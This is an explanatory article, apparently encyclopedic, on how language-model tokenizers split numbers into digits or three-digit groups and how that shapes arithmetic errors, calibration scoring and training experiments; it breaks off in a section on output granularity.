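# How tokenization and discretization of numbers affect language model reasoning and errors

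## How language models read and write numbers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle numbers as text. Before a sentence reaches the model, software called a tokenizer cuts it into short strings. A number may be split into single digits, groups of up to three digits or, in older models, pieces of uneven length. Some forecasting systems also replace a quantity with a label for the range it falls in. These choices affect arithmetic, and researchers have also looked for their effects in the digits and scores that models produce most often, the confidence they state, and their forecasts. Such effects are hard to isolate because training text, training objectives and reporting habits can produce similar patterns.

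### Tokens, embeddings and the training loss

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts. Developers fix the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 entries and GPT-5's has 200,019, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. Most entries are words, parts of words or punctuation, and a small share are strings of digits.

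GPT-5's tokenizer cuts the number in "The city has 2718281 residents" into three tokens: 271, 828 and 1. Each token has an index in the vocabulary that is unrelated to the value of its digits. The model uses the index to look up an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. A tutorial by Anthropic gives 4,096 as a common length for that list in open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Training sets the numbers in the list. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) points out that it does so without reference to the value a token denotes, so anything a model learns about the difference between 153 and 154 comes from the contexts in which the two appear.

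Training itself is a guessing exercise on a vast scale. At every position in the text the model assigns a probability to each entry in the vocabulary, and the training program compares that distribution with the token that actually comes next. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

Suppose the model has read "The city has 271" and the next token is 828, with one more digit to follow. If the model gave 828 a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave 828 only 0.02, the loss is 3.91. The loss depends only on the probability given to 828, so it is the same whether the other 0.98 went to 829, which would put the population off by 10, or to 100, which would put it off by 7,280. Dutulescu and colleagues describe this as treating number tokens as unrelated classes.

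When a number spans several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, and its loss is the sum of the token losses. If a model gives 271 a probability of 0.2, then 828 a probability of 0.5, then 1 a probability of 0.1, the whole number has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.61. To write a number, the model produces a probability distribution over the next token, the software around it picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The model therefore writes a number from its most significant digits to its least, and the early digits are already in the text when it predicts the later ones.

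### How tokenizers cut numbers

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, originally a compression method (described in Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). The program starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. It merges that pair into a new token throughout the sample, then repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance. To tokenize new text, it applies the same merges in the same order.

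This method considers only frequency, not place value, so it treats numbers inconsistently. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-3 after it had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens built this way. Singh and Strouse show that in GPT-3's vocabulary, 710 has its own token and 711 does not. Buckley (2024), in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, notes that the years from 1930 to 2020 got their own tokens, as did 10000. Even neighboring numbers could be split differently. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer split 2249 into 2|249, 2250 into 22|50 and 2251 into 225|1. Learning to add numbers split one way therefore did little to help a model add numbers split another way.

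Developers fixed this one step earlier in the process. Before any merging, a pretokenizer splits the raw text into chunks, and merges never cross from one chunk to the next. The rule for making chunks therefore sets an upper limit on which tokens can form, as Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, explain. GPT-2's rule put no cap of three on a run of digits. Newer rules do put a cap on it, and the two common caps, one digit and three, give three ways of cutting 2718281:

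- Single-digit tokenization makes every digit its own token: 2|7|1|8|2|8|1.
- Three-digit tokenization with left-to-right grouping counts from the first digit: 271|828|1.
- Three-digit tokenization with right-to-left grouping counts from the last digit: 2|718|281.

A tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits needs ten digit tokens in its vocabulary. One that uses groups of up to three digits needs 1,110 (10 + 100 + 1,000), because 7, 07 and 007 are different strings. Grouping also shortens the text, so a seven-digit number takes three tokens instead of seven.

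Tokenizers group digits from the left largely because the program that matches the rule "one to three digits" starts at the left and takes as many as it can. Grouping from the right requires finding the end of the number first. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open-weight model from the American company Arcee, describes how the company's first pattern for doing this took minutes on individual documents that contained very long strings of digits. The final version caps a run at 510 characters, separates a leading group of one or two digits where needed, and splits the rest into threes. Arcee chose to group from the right because Singh and Strouse had found that it improves arithmetic.

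The direction of grouping determines the place value of each token. With left-to-right grouping, 271828 becomes 271|828 and 2718281 becomes 271|828|1. The first token means 271 thousand in one number and 2.71 million in the other, and only the number of digits that follow distinguishes the two. With right-to-left grouping, the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and ones, the one before it always holds the thousands, and the splits fall where commas go in numbers written in English.

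Grouping digits from the right keeps place value fixed in whole numbers, but after a decimal point, grouping from the left does this, because the first group always begins with the tenths. The point splits a number into two runs of digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025), a paper on digit bias, illustrates left-to-right grouping with 2718281.828459045, which becomes 271|828|1|.|828|459|045. A rule that groups every run from the right would split 0.8284 into 0|.|8|284 and 0.828 into 0|.|828, so the same tenths digit would stand alone in one number and be in a group of three in the other.

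### Which models use which scheme

How an open-weight model splits numbers can be determined exactly, because developers publish the tokenizer file along with the model. The program llama.cpp, which runs such models on ordinary computers, needs each model's splitting rule. OpenTransformer's *llama.cpp-prismml / src /llama-vocab.cpp*, a copy of its tokenizer code, quotes many of these rules from the original files. *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a third-party port of OpenAI's tokenizer library, covers several of the same model families. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) classifies 19 commonly tested model families by the largest integer that has its own token. For closed models, the best recent check is *AI-rithmetic*, by six Google researchers (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026).

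| Model family | Number tokenization | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o, o3, gpt-oss | Three-digit, left to right | Public tokenizer, in *tiktoken 3.5.1* |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Three-digit, left to right | Public tokenizer, per Bie and colleagues |
| Meta Llama 3 | Three-digit, left to right | Splitting rule, in OpenTransformer |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Three-digit, left to right | Splitting rule, in *tiktoken 3.5.1* |
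| MiniMax M2 | Three-digit, left to right | Splitting rule, in OpenTransformer |
| Arcee Trinity Large | Three-digit, right to left | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Cohere Tiny Aya | Three-digit, right to left | Splitting rule, in OpenTransformer |
| Alibaba Qwen 2 and 3.5 | Single-digit | Splitting rule, in OpenTransformer |
| Mistral (Tekken tokenizer) | Single-digit | Splitting rule, in OpenTransformer |
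| xAI Grok 2 | Single-digit | Splitting rule, in OpenTransformer |
| Google Gemma 3 | Single-digit | Vocabulary file, per Baeumel and colleagues |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | Single-digit (inferred) | Token counts, per Bie and colleagues |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 | Three-digit (inferred), direction not established | Token counts, per Bie and colleagues |

Developers can change how a model family tokenizes numbers from one generation to the next. Llama 2 split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 splits them into groups of three. Baeumel and colleagues report the same change between Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4.

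The evidence for the last two rows is weaker than for the others. Anthropic and Google have not published the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini, but both offer a service that reports how many tokens a text would use. Bie and colleagues sent these services numbers of increasing length. For Gemini 2.5, a number of d digits added d tokens, which suggests that each digit is a separate token and there is no grouping direction to determine. (In Buckley's 2024 list, Gemini 1.5 Pro groups digits in threes from the left, so either Google changed its scheme or that entry was wrong.) For Claude Opus 4.1, the count rose by d/3, rounded up. This shows that the groups have three digits, but not whether grouping starts from the left or the right, because 271|828|1 and 2|718|281 both use three tokens.

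In 2024, Buckley tested whether Claude 3's tokenizer groups digits from the left or the right. He asked the model to copy "1000" and nothing else, and limited the length of its answer. The model returned nothing with a limit of one token, "1" with two, and "1000" with three. This suggests grouping from the right, because grouping from the left would have produced "100" before the final "0". The first token, which produced no text, seems to be a hidden marker that comes before numbers.

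It is less clear whether this still holds for today's Claude models. Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the same text can now take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens. The stas-in-ops post *opus 4.7* (2026) compared token counts before and after the change and found those for digits unchanged, but this is again evidence only about group size. *ctok*, an unofficial token counter that covers Claude 3 through Claude Fable 5, groups digits from the right, but according to its documentation, Claude exposes no token boundaries and the direction of grouping does not affect the count. Meister and colleagues, who also worked from a reverse-engineered rule, give Claude the same one-to-three-digit groups as GPT-4o. Of these sources, only Buckley's test provides direct evidence, and it concerns a model from 2024.

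Playcode, a software vendor, found that the token counts OpenAI reported for three of its later models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, exactly matched those from a public tokenizer. The match on whole texts makes it likely that the models use this tokenizer, though this is inferred only from counts.

### Cutting, binning and rounding

Splitting a number into tokens loses no information, even when the tokens are coarse. Joining 271, 828 and 1 gives back the original number, 2718281, and GPT-2's uneven pieces can be rejoined just as exactly. A bad split can still make a calculation harder to learn.

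Binning loses information because it replaces a value with the label of the interval it falls in, such as "2.5 to 3 million". 2718281 and 2900000 then have the same label, and no later step can separate them. To convert the label back into a number, a system typically uses a fixed value such as the midpoint, 2.75 million, which can be off by up to half the width of the interval.

A language model may write "about 2.7 million" or "70% sure" even though its vocabulary lets it write 2718281 or 73%. The numbers 70 and 73 each take one token under three-digit tokenization and two under single-digit tokenization, so rounding 73 to 70 makes the answer no shorter or more precise under either scheme. The rounding must therefore have another source, such as the answers the model's trainers rewarded or the text it learned from, since people also round without using a tokenizer.

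Confusing these problems leads to the wrong fix. Narrower bins reduce the error from binning, but they don't help a model that could already write 73%.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Testing whether rounding or binning harms probabilities requires a way to score them. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 80% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely should happen.

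Expected calibration error quantifies this. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that occurred, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. These bins are unrelated to how the model encodes numbers. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower values are better for both measures.

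Suppose a model assigns probabilities to ten future events. It assigns 80% to five of them, and three of those happen. It assigns 20% to the other five, and one happens. The gap between the assigned probability and the observed frequency is 0.2 in the first group (0.8 against 0.6) and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the squared errors sum to 3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.40 in the first group and 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80 in the second. The total of 2.20, divided by ten events, gives 0.22.

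A model that predicts 40% for every event has a calibration error of zero, because four of the ten events happened. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24, which is worse than the first model's. The first model was overconfident, but it separated likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration error does not measure. Judging the forecasts by calibration alone would therefore favor the model that always predicts 40%.

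The Brier score avoids the trap because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports their true probability. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports r, the expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero only at r = q, so reporting a probability above or below q makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes 70% but reports 90% expects a score 0.04 worse than if they had reported 70%.

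The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is also proper, and it has the same formula as the cross-entropy loss. Training on next tokens therefore rewards accurate token probabilities. The 90 in a phrase like "90% sure" is also text, so the loss on it measures how well the model predicted that someone would write 90 there, regardless of whether the claim was true.

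## Grouping digits into tokens and errors in arithmetic

People who add on paper line up the digits, ones under ones and tens under tens. A model with three-digit tokenization receives groups of digits instead. How well those groups line up depends on whether the tokenizer groups digits from the left or the right.

### One sum, grouped two ways

Singh and Strouse illustrate the problem with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. With right-to-left grouping, the sum looks like this:

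```
   8|302|080
+  3|529|456
= 11|831|536
```

Each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. If a pair added up to 1,000 or more, a 1 would carry to the next group on the left, as in ordinary addition.

With left-to-right grouping, the same sum becomes:

```
  830|208|0
+ 352|945|6
= 118|315|36
```

The two operands' groups still line up with each other, but the answer has eight digits instead of seven, so its groups start one place higher. The second groups give 208 + 945 = 1153, which leaves 153 and carries a 1. The first groups then give 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183. The answer's first token holds only 118, so the remaining 3 joins the 15 of 153 to make the second token, 315. The last 3 of 153 joins the 6 to make the third token, 36. The second and third tokens therefore each combine digits from two different group sums.

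The extra digit in the answer causes the misalignment. If the first number were 2302080, the answer would be 5831536, and left-to-right grouping would give 230|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 583|153|6, with the groups aligned.

### What commas did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse measured the effect in OpenAI's 2023 models. They couldn't change the tokenizer because OpenAI's service accepted text and not tokens, so they added commas to the numbers. A comma always gets its own token, so the commas in 8,302,080 split its digits into groups of three from the right. The test had 90 sums with operands of seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples in the same format. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

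Commas might also help by making the text more familiar, since they are the usual way to write large numbers in English. To test this, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, periods, dollar signs and hash signs, writing 8302080 as 8#302#080, for example. GPT-3.5 did about as well with these as with commas. Separators also add tokens, which could help because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. But separators that preserved the left-to-right groups (830,208,0) added just as many tokens and often lowered accuracy. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't close the gap either.

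In another test, GPT-3.5 received the problem without commas and repeated it with right-to-left grouping before answering. It did nearly as well as when the problem came with commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. GPT-3.5 could evidently convert between the two groupings, but it needed to write out the conversion to benefit.

Singh and Strouse generated 1,300 more sums with controlled answer lengths. With left-to-right grouping, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of the sums whose answers were longer than both operands. Except for a few that were invalid or had the wrong length, the wrong answers all had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the worked example, the fourth digit is the 3 that did not fit in the first token.

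When the answer was as long as one of the operands, GPT-3.5 missed only 56 of 900 sums with left-to-right grouping. With right-to-left grouping, it missed 25 of all 1,300 sums. Nearly all of these errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. The number of carries in a sum had no clear effect on accuracy.

Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. It shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an unhelpful grouping of digits.

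### Errors in sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues tested later models on much longer numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for every model that worked without a code tool, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

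Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, digits of different place value are added together, as if one number had been shifted. A wrong answer counts as a misalignment error if its first six digits match the sum produced by shifting one number up to ten places in either direction. For example, 555555 + 123456 = 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts. With 20 possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

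A close carry error is a wrong carry where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10, counting any 1 carried into it. To find these errors, Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit from the left. The error counts if that digit is 1 too high and the column to its right adds up to 9, or if it is 1 too low and that column adds up to 10. For 10 + 19, an answer of 39 instead of 29 would count, because the tens digit is 1 too high and the ones add up to 9.

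Carries are awkward for a model that writes from left to right, because they start from the rightmost digits, which it writes last. If two digits add up to 9, their column carries only if the column to its right does, and that may depend on the column to the right of that one.

| Model | Number tokenization | Errors that fit either type | Usual shift in misalignment errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Three-digit (inferred) | 87.9% | 3 places |
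| GPT-4o | Three-digit | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | Three-digit | 62.9% | Mixed directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single-digit (inferred) | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single-digit (inferred) | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | Single-digit | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some of the other errors were runaway answers, which are at least 50% longer than the correct sum.

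The typical size of misalignment errors suggests that tokenization is a cause. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o usually misalign digits by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one place. In both groups, this is the length of one token.

GPT-5's accuracy also rose and fell in a cycle of three digits, and was significantly higher when the length of the operands was divisible by three. Bie and colleagues looked for the same cycle in the other models by breaking down each model's misalignment rate into frequencies. They found a clear peak at one cycle per three digits for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and none for the models with single-digit tokenization.

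The mismatch that Singh and Strouse found can't explain this cycle by itself, because the sum of two random numbers of equal length is one digit longer than either about 60% of the time, and that share hardly changes with length. The size of the last token does change with length. A 60-digit number fills 20 three-digit tokens exactly, while a 61-digit number needs another token for its last digit. Bie and colleagues suggest that mixing tokens of different lengths makes misalignment more likely.

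Close carry errors looked more like independent accidents. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the model had a probability p of 2% of getting each close carry wrong, it would solve 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, of sums with 15 close carries. The probability that its first error comes after exactly i correct close carries is p(1 − p)ⁱ.

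To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries. About one column in five is a close carry, so these sums typically had about 75 digits. They set p for each model to match its overall error rate on these sums, then compared the predicted position of the first error with the actual one. The two were often similar, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

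### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced all of these. The later tests measure how often models fail at elementary number tasks, but they don't classify the errors as misalignments or close carries.

*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of such tasks, from addition to finding a particular digit. At the time, GPT-4o's accuracy on whole-number addition dropped from nearly 100% for the shortest numbers to about 15% for the longest. Ni (2026) ran the benchmark on newer models in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*. On the longer numbers, GPT-5.4 got 40.2% of the answers exactly right, Claude Opus 4.6 got 50.0%, and Gemini 3 got 63.4% with minimal reasoning and 85.0% with extended reasoning. These figures combine all the tasks, many of which are harder than addition.

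Models did better on shorter numbers in an informal test. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) tested models on seven multiplications, five times each, the largest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. No model had solved the largest multiplication in May 2025, but the answer key was wrong then because JavaScript had rounded the product. Some of the apparent progress on that problem may therefore come from the corrected key.

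### Training the same model with different tokenizers

GPT-5 and Gemini differ in far more than how they split numbers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of tokenization. Singh and Strouse wrote that the best experiment would be to train the same model on the same data with different number tokenizers, but they considered it too expensive for academic researchers. Several groups have since run this experiment with small models.

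Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared base 10, where each digit is a token, with base 100 and base 1000 in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*. In base 1000, each token stands for one of a thousand values, and digits are grouped from right to left. They trained models from the open-weight Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 8,192 to 524,288 additions or multiplications of numbers with up to ten digits.

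Models trained from scratch needed less data to reach a given level of performance in base 10 than in the other two bases, at every model size. In multiplication, base 10's lead grew with more data. But when training started from Pythia models already trained on text, the three bases did about equally well at addition. Pythia's original tokenizer uses multi-digit tokens, which may have offset the advantage of single digits.

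Models trained from scratch did worse with base 1000 than with base 10. Misaligned groups cannot explain this, because base 1000's place values were aligned. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to token frequency. Each digit token in base 10 appeared at least ten times as often in the training data as the tokens of the larger bases. Base 10 also requires less learning, since a model needs the sums of only 100 pairs to add single digits, but a million pairs to add groups of three.

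In *From Digits to Decisions*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a comparison closer to normal language-model training. It trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters on the same mix of web text, mathematics and code, about 120 billion tokens in all. It adjusted the number of layers so that models with larger vocabularies did not have more parameters. The table shows the average accuracy on simple arithmetic problems, with five solved examples before each.

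| Digits | Byte-pair encoding only | Three-digit, left to right | Three-digit, right to left | Single-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Right-to-left grouping did better than left-to-right grouping, and with three or more digits, single-digit tokenization did much better than either. All the models were weak, though, and the gaps were smaller on word problems.

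Yang and colleagues found the same order when they trained models of 900 million parameters on numbers of up to eight digits. Single-digit tokens gave the best accuracy on whole-number addition, decimal addition and multiplication, with a large lead on numbers longer than those in training. Larger models narrowed the gap, but even at 3 billion parameters, two- and three-digit tokens did no better than single digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) also reports that single digits beat three-digit tokens in small models, though they make the tokenized text longer. In later experiments, Baeumel and colleagues traced the effect mainly to output granularity, meaning how much of the answer the model must produce in one prediction.

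Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, looked for tokenizer properties that predict a model's performance before training. Meister trained language models that differed only in their tokenizers and found that measures of digit handling correlated with task accuracy. One measure compares a tokenizer's splits with right-to-left groups of three. It therefore favors aligned place values, but it also treats three as the ideal group size, which the experiments above give reason to doubt.

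Hugging Face switched Llama 3 8B Instruct to right-to-left digit grouping without retraining it, and its average accuracy in addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%. This test, which added no separators, supports Singh and Strouse's result. In sums where the answer needed an extra token, right-to-left grouping was more accurate at most lengths but slightly less accurate when the operands' length was divisible by three.

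Switching the same model to single digits made its accuracy collapse after a few digits. Yang and colleagues also found that a trained Llama model became less accurate when they changed its tokenizer during further training. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, separated the digits of each operand with vertical bars, without changing the tokenizer. The final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, was 56.3% accurate with the bars and 85.9% accurate without them. The gap is large, although the two sets contained different sums. Single digits seem to help only a model that learned to calculate with them.

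### Unfamiliar scripts and number formats

GPT-3.5 did about equally well with commas, hash signs and dollar signs, which suggests that only the grouping mattered. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. They wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, and in six international number formats. They focused their analysis on four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

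Replacing ordinary digits with those of another script reduced average accuracy by about 66–87%. The models could mostly read these digits, since they got 77–92% right on average when asked only to convert numbers into ordinary digits. Arithmetic accuracy improved most when the prompt included a table matching the digits of the two scripts.

Reddy and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of a correct answer. Each additional token per digit multiplied the odds by 0.82 in the script experiment and by 0.60 in the format experiment. The scripts themselves had much larger effects. With the number of tokens per digit held constant, Perso-Arabic digits multiplied the odds by 0.28 and Chinese numerals by 0.03. The token count is also partly a measure of familiarity, because scripts rare in training text tend to need more tokens per digit.

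Comparing number formats separates the effect of grouping from that of familiarity more clearly. GPT-4o's tokenizer groups the digits of 922,436.38 the same way whether a comma or a thin space separates the thousands. Yet across the models, using the space lowered the odds of a correct answer by 63%. The models did worst with 922.436,38, a format common in Europe and Latin America. Reddy and colleagues found that period-separated groups of digits in training text often came from internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic.

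The choice of separator may have mattered so little in Singh and Strouse's experiments because they always gave the model solved examples in the same format. When Reddy and colleagues added two examples to the prompt, accuracy rose by 20–60%. Models seem to handle an unusual format much better when the prompt includes examples of it.

Of the four models Reddy and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with both unfamiliar scripts and formatted numbers. It was also the only one with single-digit tokenization, and they suggest that this contributed. They cite *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* for the idea that splitting numbers into small pieces hurts performance. That paper got its best results by encoding each number as a single token, but among ordinary tokenizers it found that single digits worked better than groups of three. Gemini differs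 from the other models in many ways, so its results are weak evidence against that finding.

### Errors that tokenization does not explain

The main objection to blaming three-digit tokens is that, in Bie and colleagues' own data, models with single-digit tokenization made more misalignment errors overall, and both kinds of model made close carry errors.

Longer tokens may make long numbers easier to align, as Bie and colleagues suggest. Single-digit tokens leave up to three times as many items to match up as three-digit tokens do. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this idea. Their models were trained on numbers of up to ten digits, which take up to four tokens in base 1000. An 11-digit number also takes four tokens, and a model using base 1000 reached 90% accuracy when it added numbers of up to eight digits to an 11-digit number. When an operand needed a fifth token, accuracy quickly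 fell to zero. In one such case, the model calculated 8748392297087 + 2 as 8748392299089, adding the 2 to each of the last two groups even though the place values were aligned.

The training experiments do not settle which scheme is better for very long numbers. Hugging Face's table stops at five digits, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested numbers close to 100 digits long. In Bie and colleagues' comparison across models, all the single-digit models came from Google, so something else in Google's training could have caused the additional misalignments. The three-digit cycle is stronger evidence, because it appears within one model, GPT-5, as the length of the numbers changes. It shows that grouping affects where GPT-5 fails, but not that GPT-5 would fail less often with single digits.

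The evidence is mixed on whether grouping digits into tokens affects carries. In GPT-3.5, off-by-one errors clustered at the ends of tokens, so grouping seems to have affected where carries failed. But Bie and colleagues' formula, which fits several models fairly well, gives every close carry the same chance of failure, wherever it falls within a token. Models that tokenize each digit separately also make these errors, so three-digit groups cannot be their only cause.

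Dalton's results suggest that deciding whether to carry is harder than carrying many times. Olmo-3 solved 96.8–100% of the problems in which a carry runs through every digit, such as 9999 + 1, depending on the training stage. Every column in that sum adds up to exactly 10 once the carry is included, so a fixed error rate per close carry would make such problems unusually hard. The model did worst, at 65.6–73.8%, on problems that look as if they will produce a long chain of carries but don't. Accuracy on six-digit sums also changed between training stages, from 68.2% after the first to 60.4% after the second and 72.8% after the third, counting only the answers that the model finished.

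## Predicting one digit or a whole number at a time

In the small training experiments, single-digit tokens worked better than three-digit tokens even when the three-digit groups' place values lined up, so misalignment can't be the whole explanation. Baeumel and colleagues' explanation is that the tokenizer determines how much of the answer the model has to produce in one prediction, and therefore what task the model trains on. They call this view of tokenization "output supervision".

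### One choice among 1,000, or three among 10

To add 347 and 231, a model with three-digit tokenization reads four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and has to pick 578 from 1,000 possible answers in a single forward pass (one run of the network). A model with single-digit tokenization reads eight tokens and picks 5, then 7, then 8, each from ten options.

A model that guesses a three-digit number at random is right equally often either way, since (1/10)³ = 1/1,000. Its total loss is also the same, since 3 × −ln(1/10) = −ln(1/1,000) ≈ 6.91. But predicting single digits gives a more specific error signal. Suppose a model puts most of its probability on 579, and only the last digit is wrong. With single digits, the training program computes low losses for the 5 and the 7 and a high loss for the last digit. With a whole-number token, it computes one high loss, which doesn't indicate which digit was wrong.

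Baeumel and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they add that the single loss gives no partial credit for correct digits. A model that had learned only that the answer begins with 5 could spread its probability evenly over the numbers from 500 to 599. Its loss would then fall from 6.91 to 4.61, the same drop as for a single-digit model that had learned only the first digit. But the whole-number model has to learn that those 100 tokens share a first digit, because nothing in the vocabulary links 578 to 579, whereas the single-digit model has one token, 5, that covers them all.

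### Varying input and output separately

Ordinary language models read and write with the same tokenizer, so comparing them can't show whether input or output tokenization matters. Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) in which they could set the two independently. Each model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and all used the same 1,003 tokens: the integers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and padding. The task was addition with answers up to 999, and the loss covered only the answer.

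They also wrote every number backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The ones digit then comes first, so any carry comes from a column the model has already computed.

The team trained 180 models in each of four conditions, with different random starting points and training settings. The table gives accuracy on 500 unseen sums.

| Input | Output | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
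| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Whole number | 0.989 | 0.968–0.998 |
| Whole number | Digits | 0.986 | 0.976–1.000 |
| Whole number | Whole number | 0.853 | 0.790–0.894 |

These figures describe the five best checkpoints (saved copies of a model from some point in training) in each condition, not typical runs. When the input and output both use whole numbers, switching either one alone to digits raises accuracy by 13 to 14 points, so the figures don't show that the output format matters more than the input format.

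The evidence that output granularity matters comes from the training curves instead. Baeumel and colleagues compared all ten random starts at one combination of training settings. Models with digits as both input and output learned quickly and reliably, while models with whole numbers as both often failed to converge. Models that mixed the two formats behaved like the unmixed models with the same output format. But the best mixed checkpoints came from other settings, with a learning rate ten times higher. Output granularity evidently affects how easily a small model learns to add, but with digit input and well-chosen settings, models that output whole numbers eventually performed nearly as well as those that output digits.

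A study of larger models also suggests that the input may matter. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, trained language models on web text mixed with addition problems, using a tokenizer that gives each number up to 999 its own token. In some runs they added a second loss that pushed the model's internal representations of numbers into a regular geometric arrangement. Accuracy on unseen sums, averaged over training, rose from 18.4% to 69.9% in a model with 53 million parameters and from 24.4% to 77.4% in one with 505 million. The output tokens stayed the same, so a change in output granularity can't explain the gain. Hong and colleagues explain that whole-number tokens don't show place value, so the model has to learn it unless the extra loss provides it.

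Two other results are consistent with the output account but don't rule out other explanations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on six-digit addition developed internal features tracking a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 when numbers were split into three-digit tokens, but not when most numbers were single six-digit tokens. The six-digit version had up to a million possible output tokens, but each token also appeared rarely in training, and Zhou and colleagues gave the same reason for the poor results of base 1000.

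In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, the gap between single-digit and multi-digit tokens depended on the operation. On a score based on relative error, where higher is better, models trained on addition alone reached 1.000 with single digits and 0.999 with multi-digit tokens. For multiplication, the scores were 0.964 and 0.564. Computing a group of digits takes far more work in a product than in a sum, so these results roughly fit the output account. Yet the gap was small for exponentiation, which is harder still (0.450 against 0.403).

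### Computing only the next digit

If the loss at each step depends on one token, training pushes the model to compute what that token requires but gives it no direct incentive to compute more. Baeumel and colleagues call this the minimal computation hypothesis. It predicts that when a model reaches the equals sign, it will have computed only the first digit of a three-digit answer if it outputs one digit at a time, but all three if it outputs the whole number at once.

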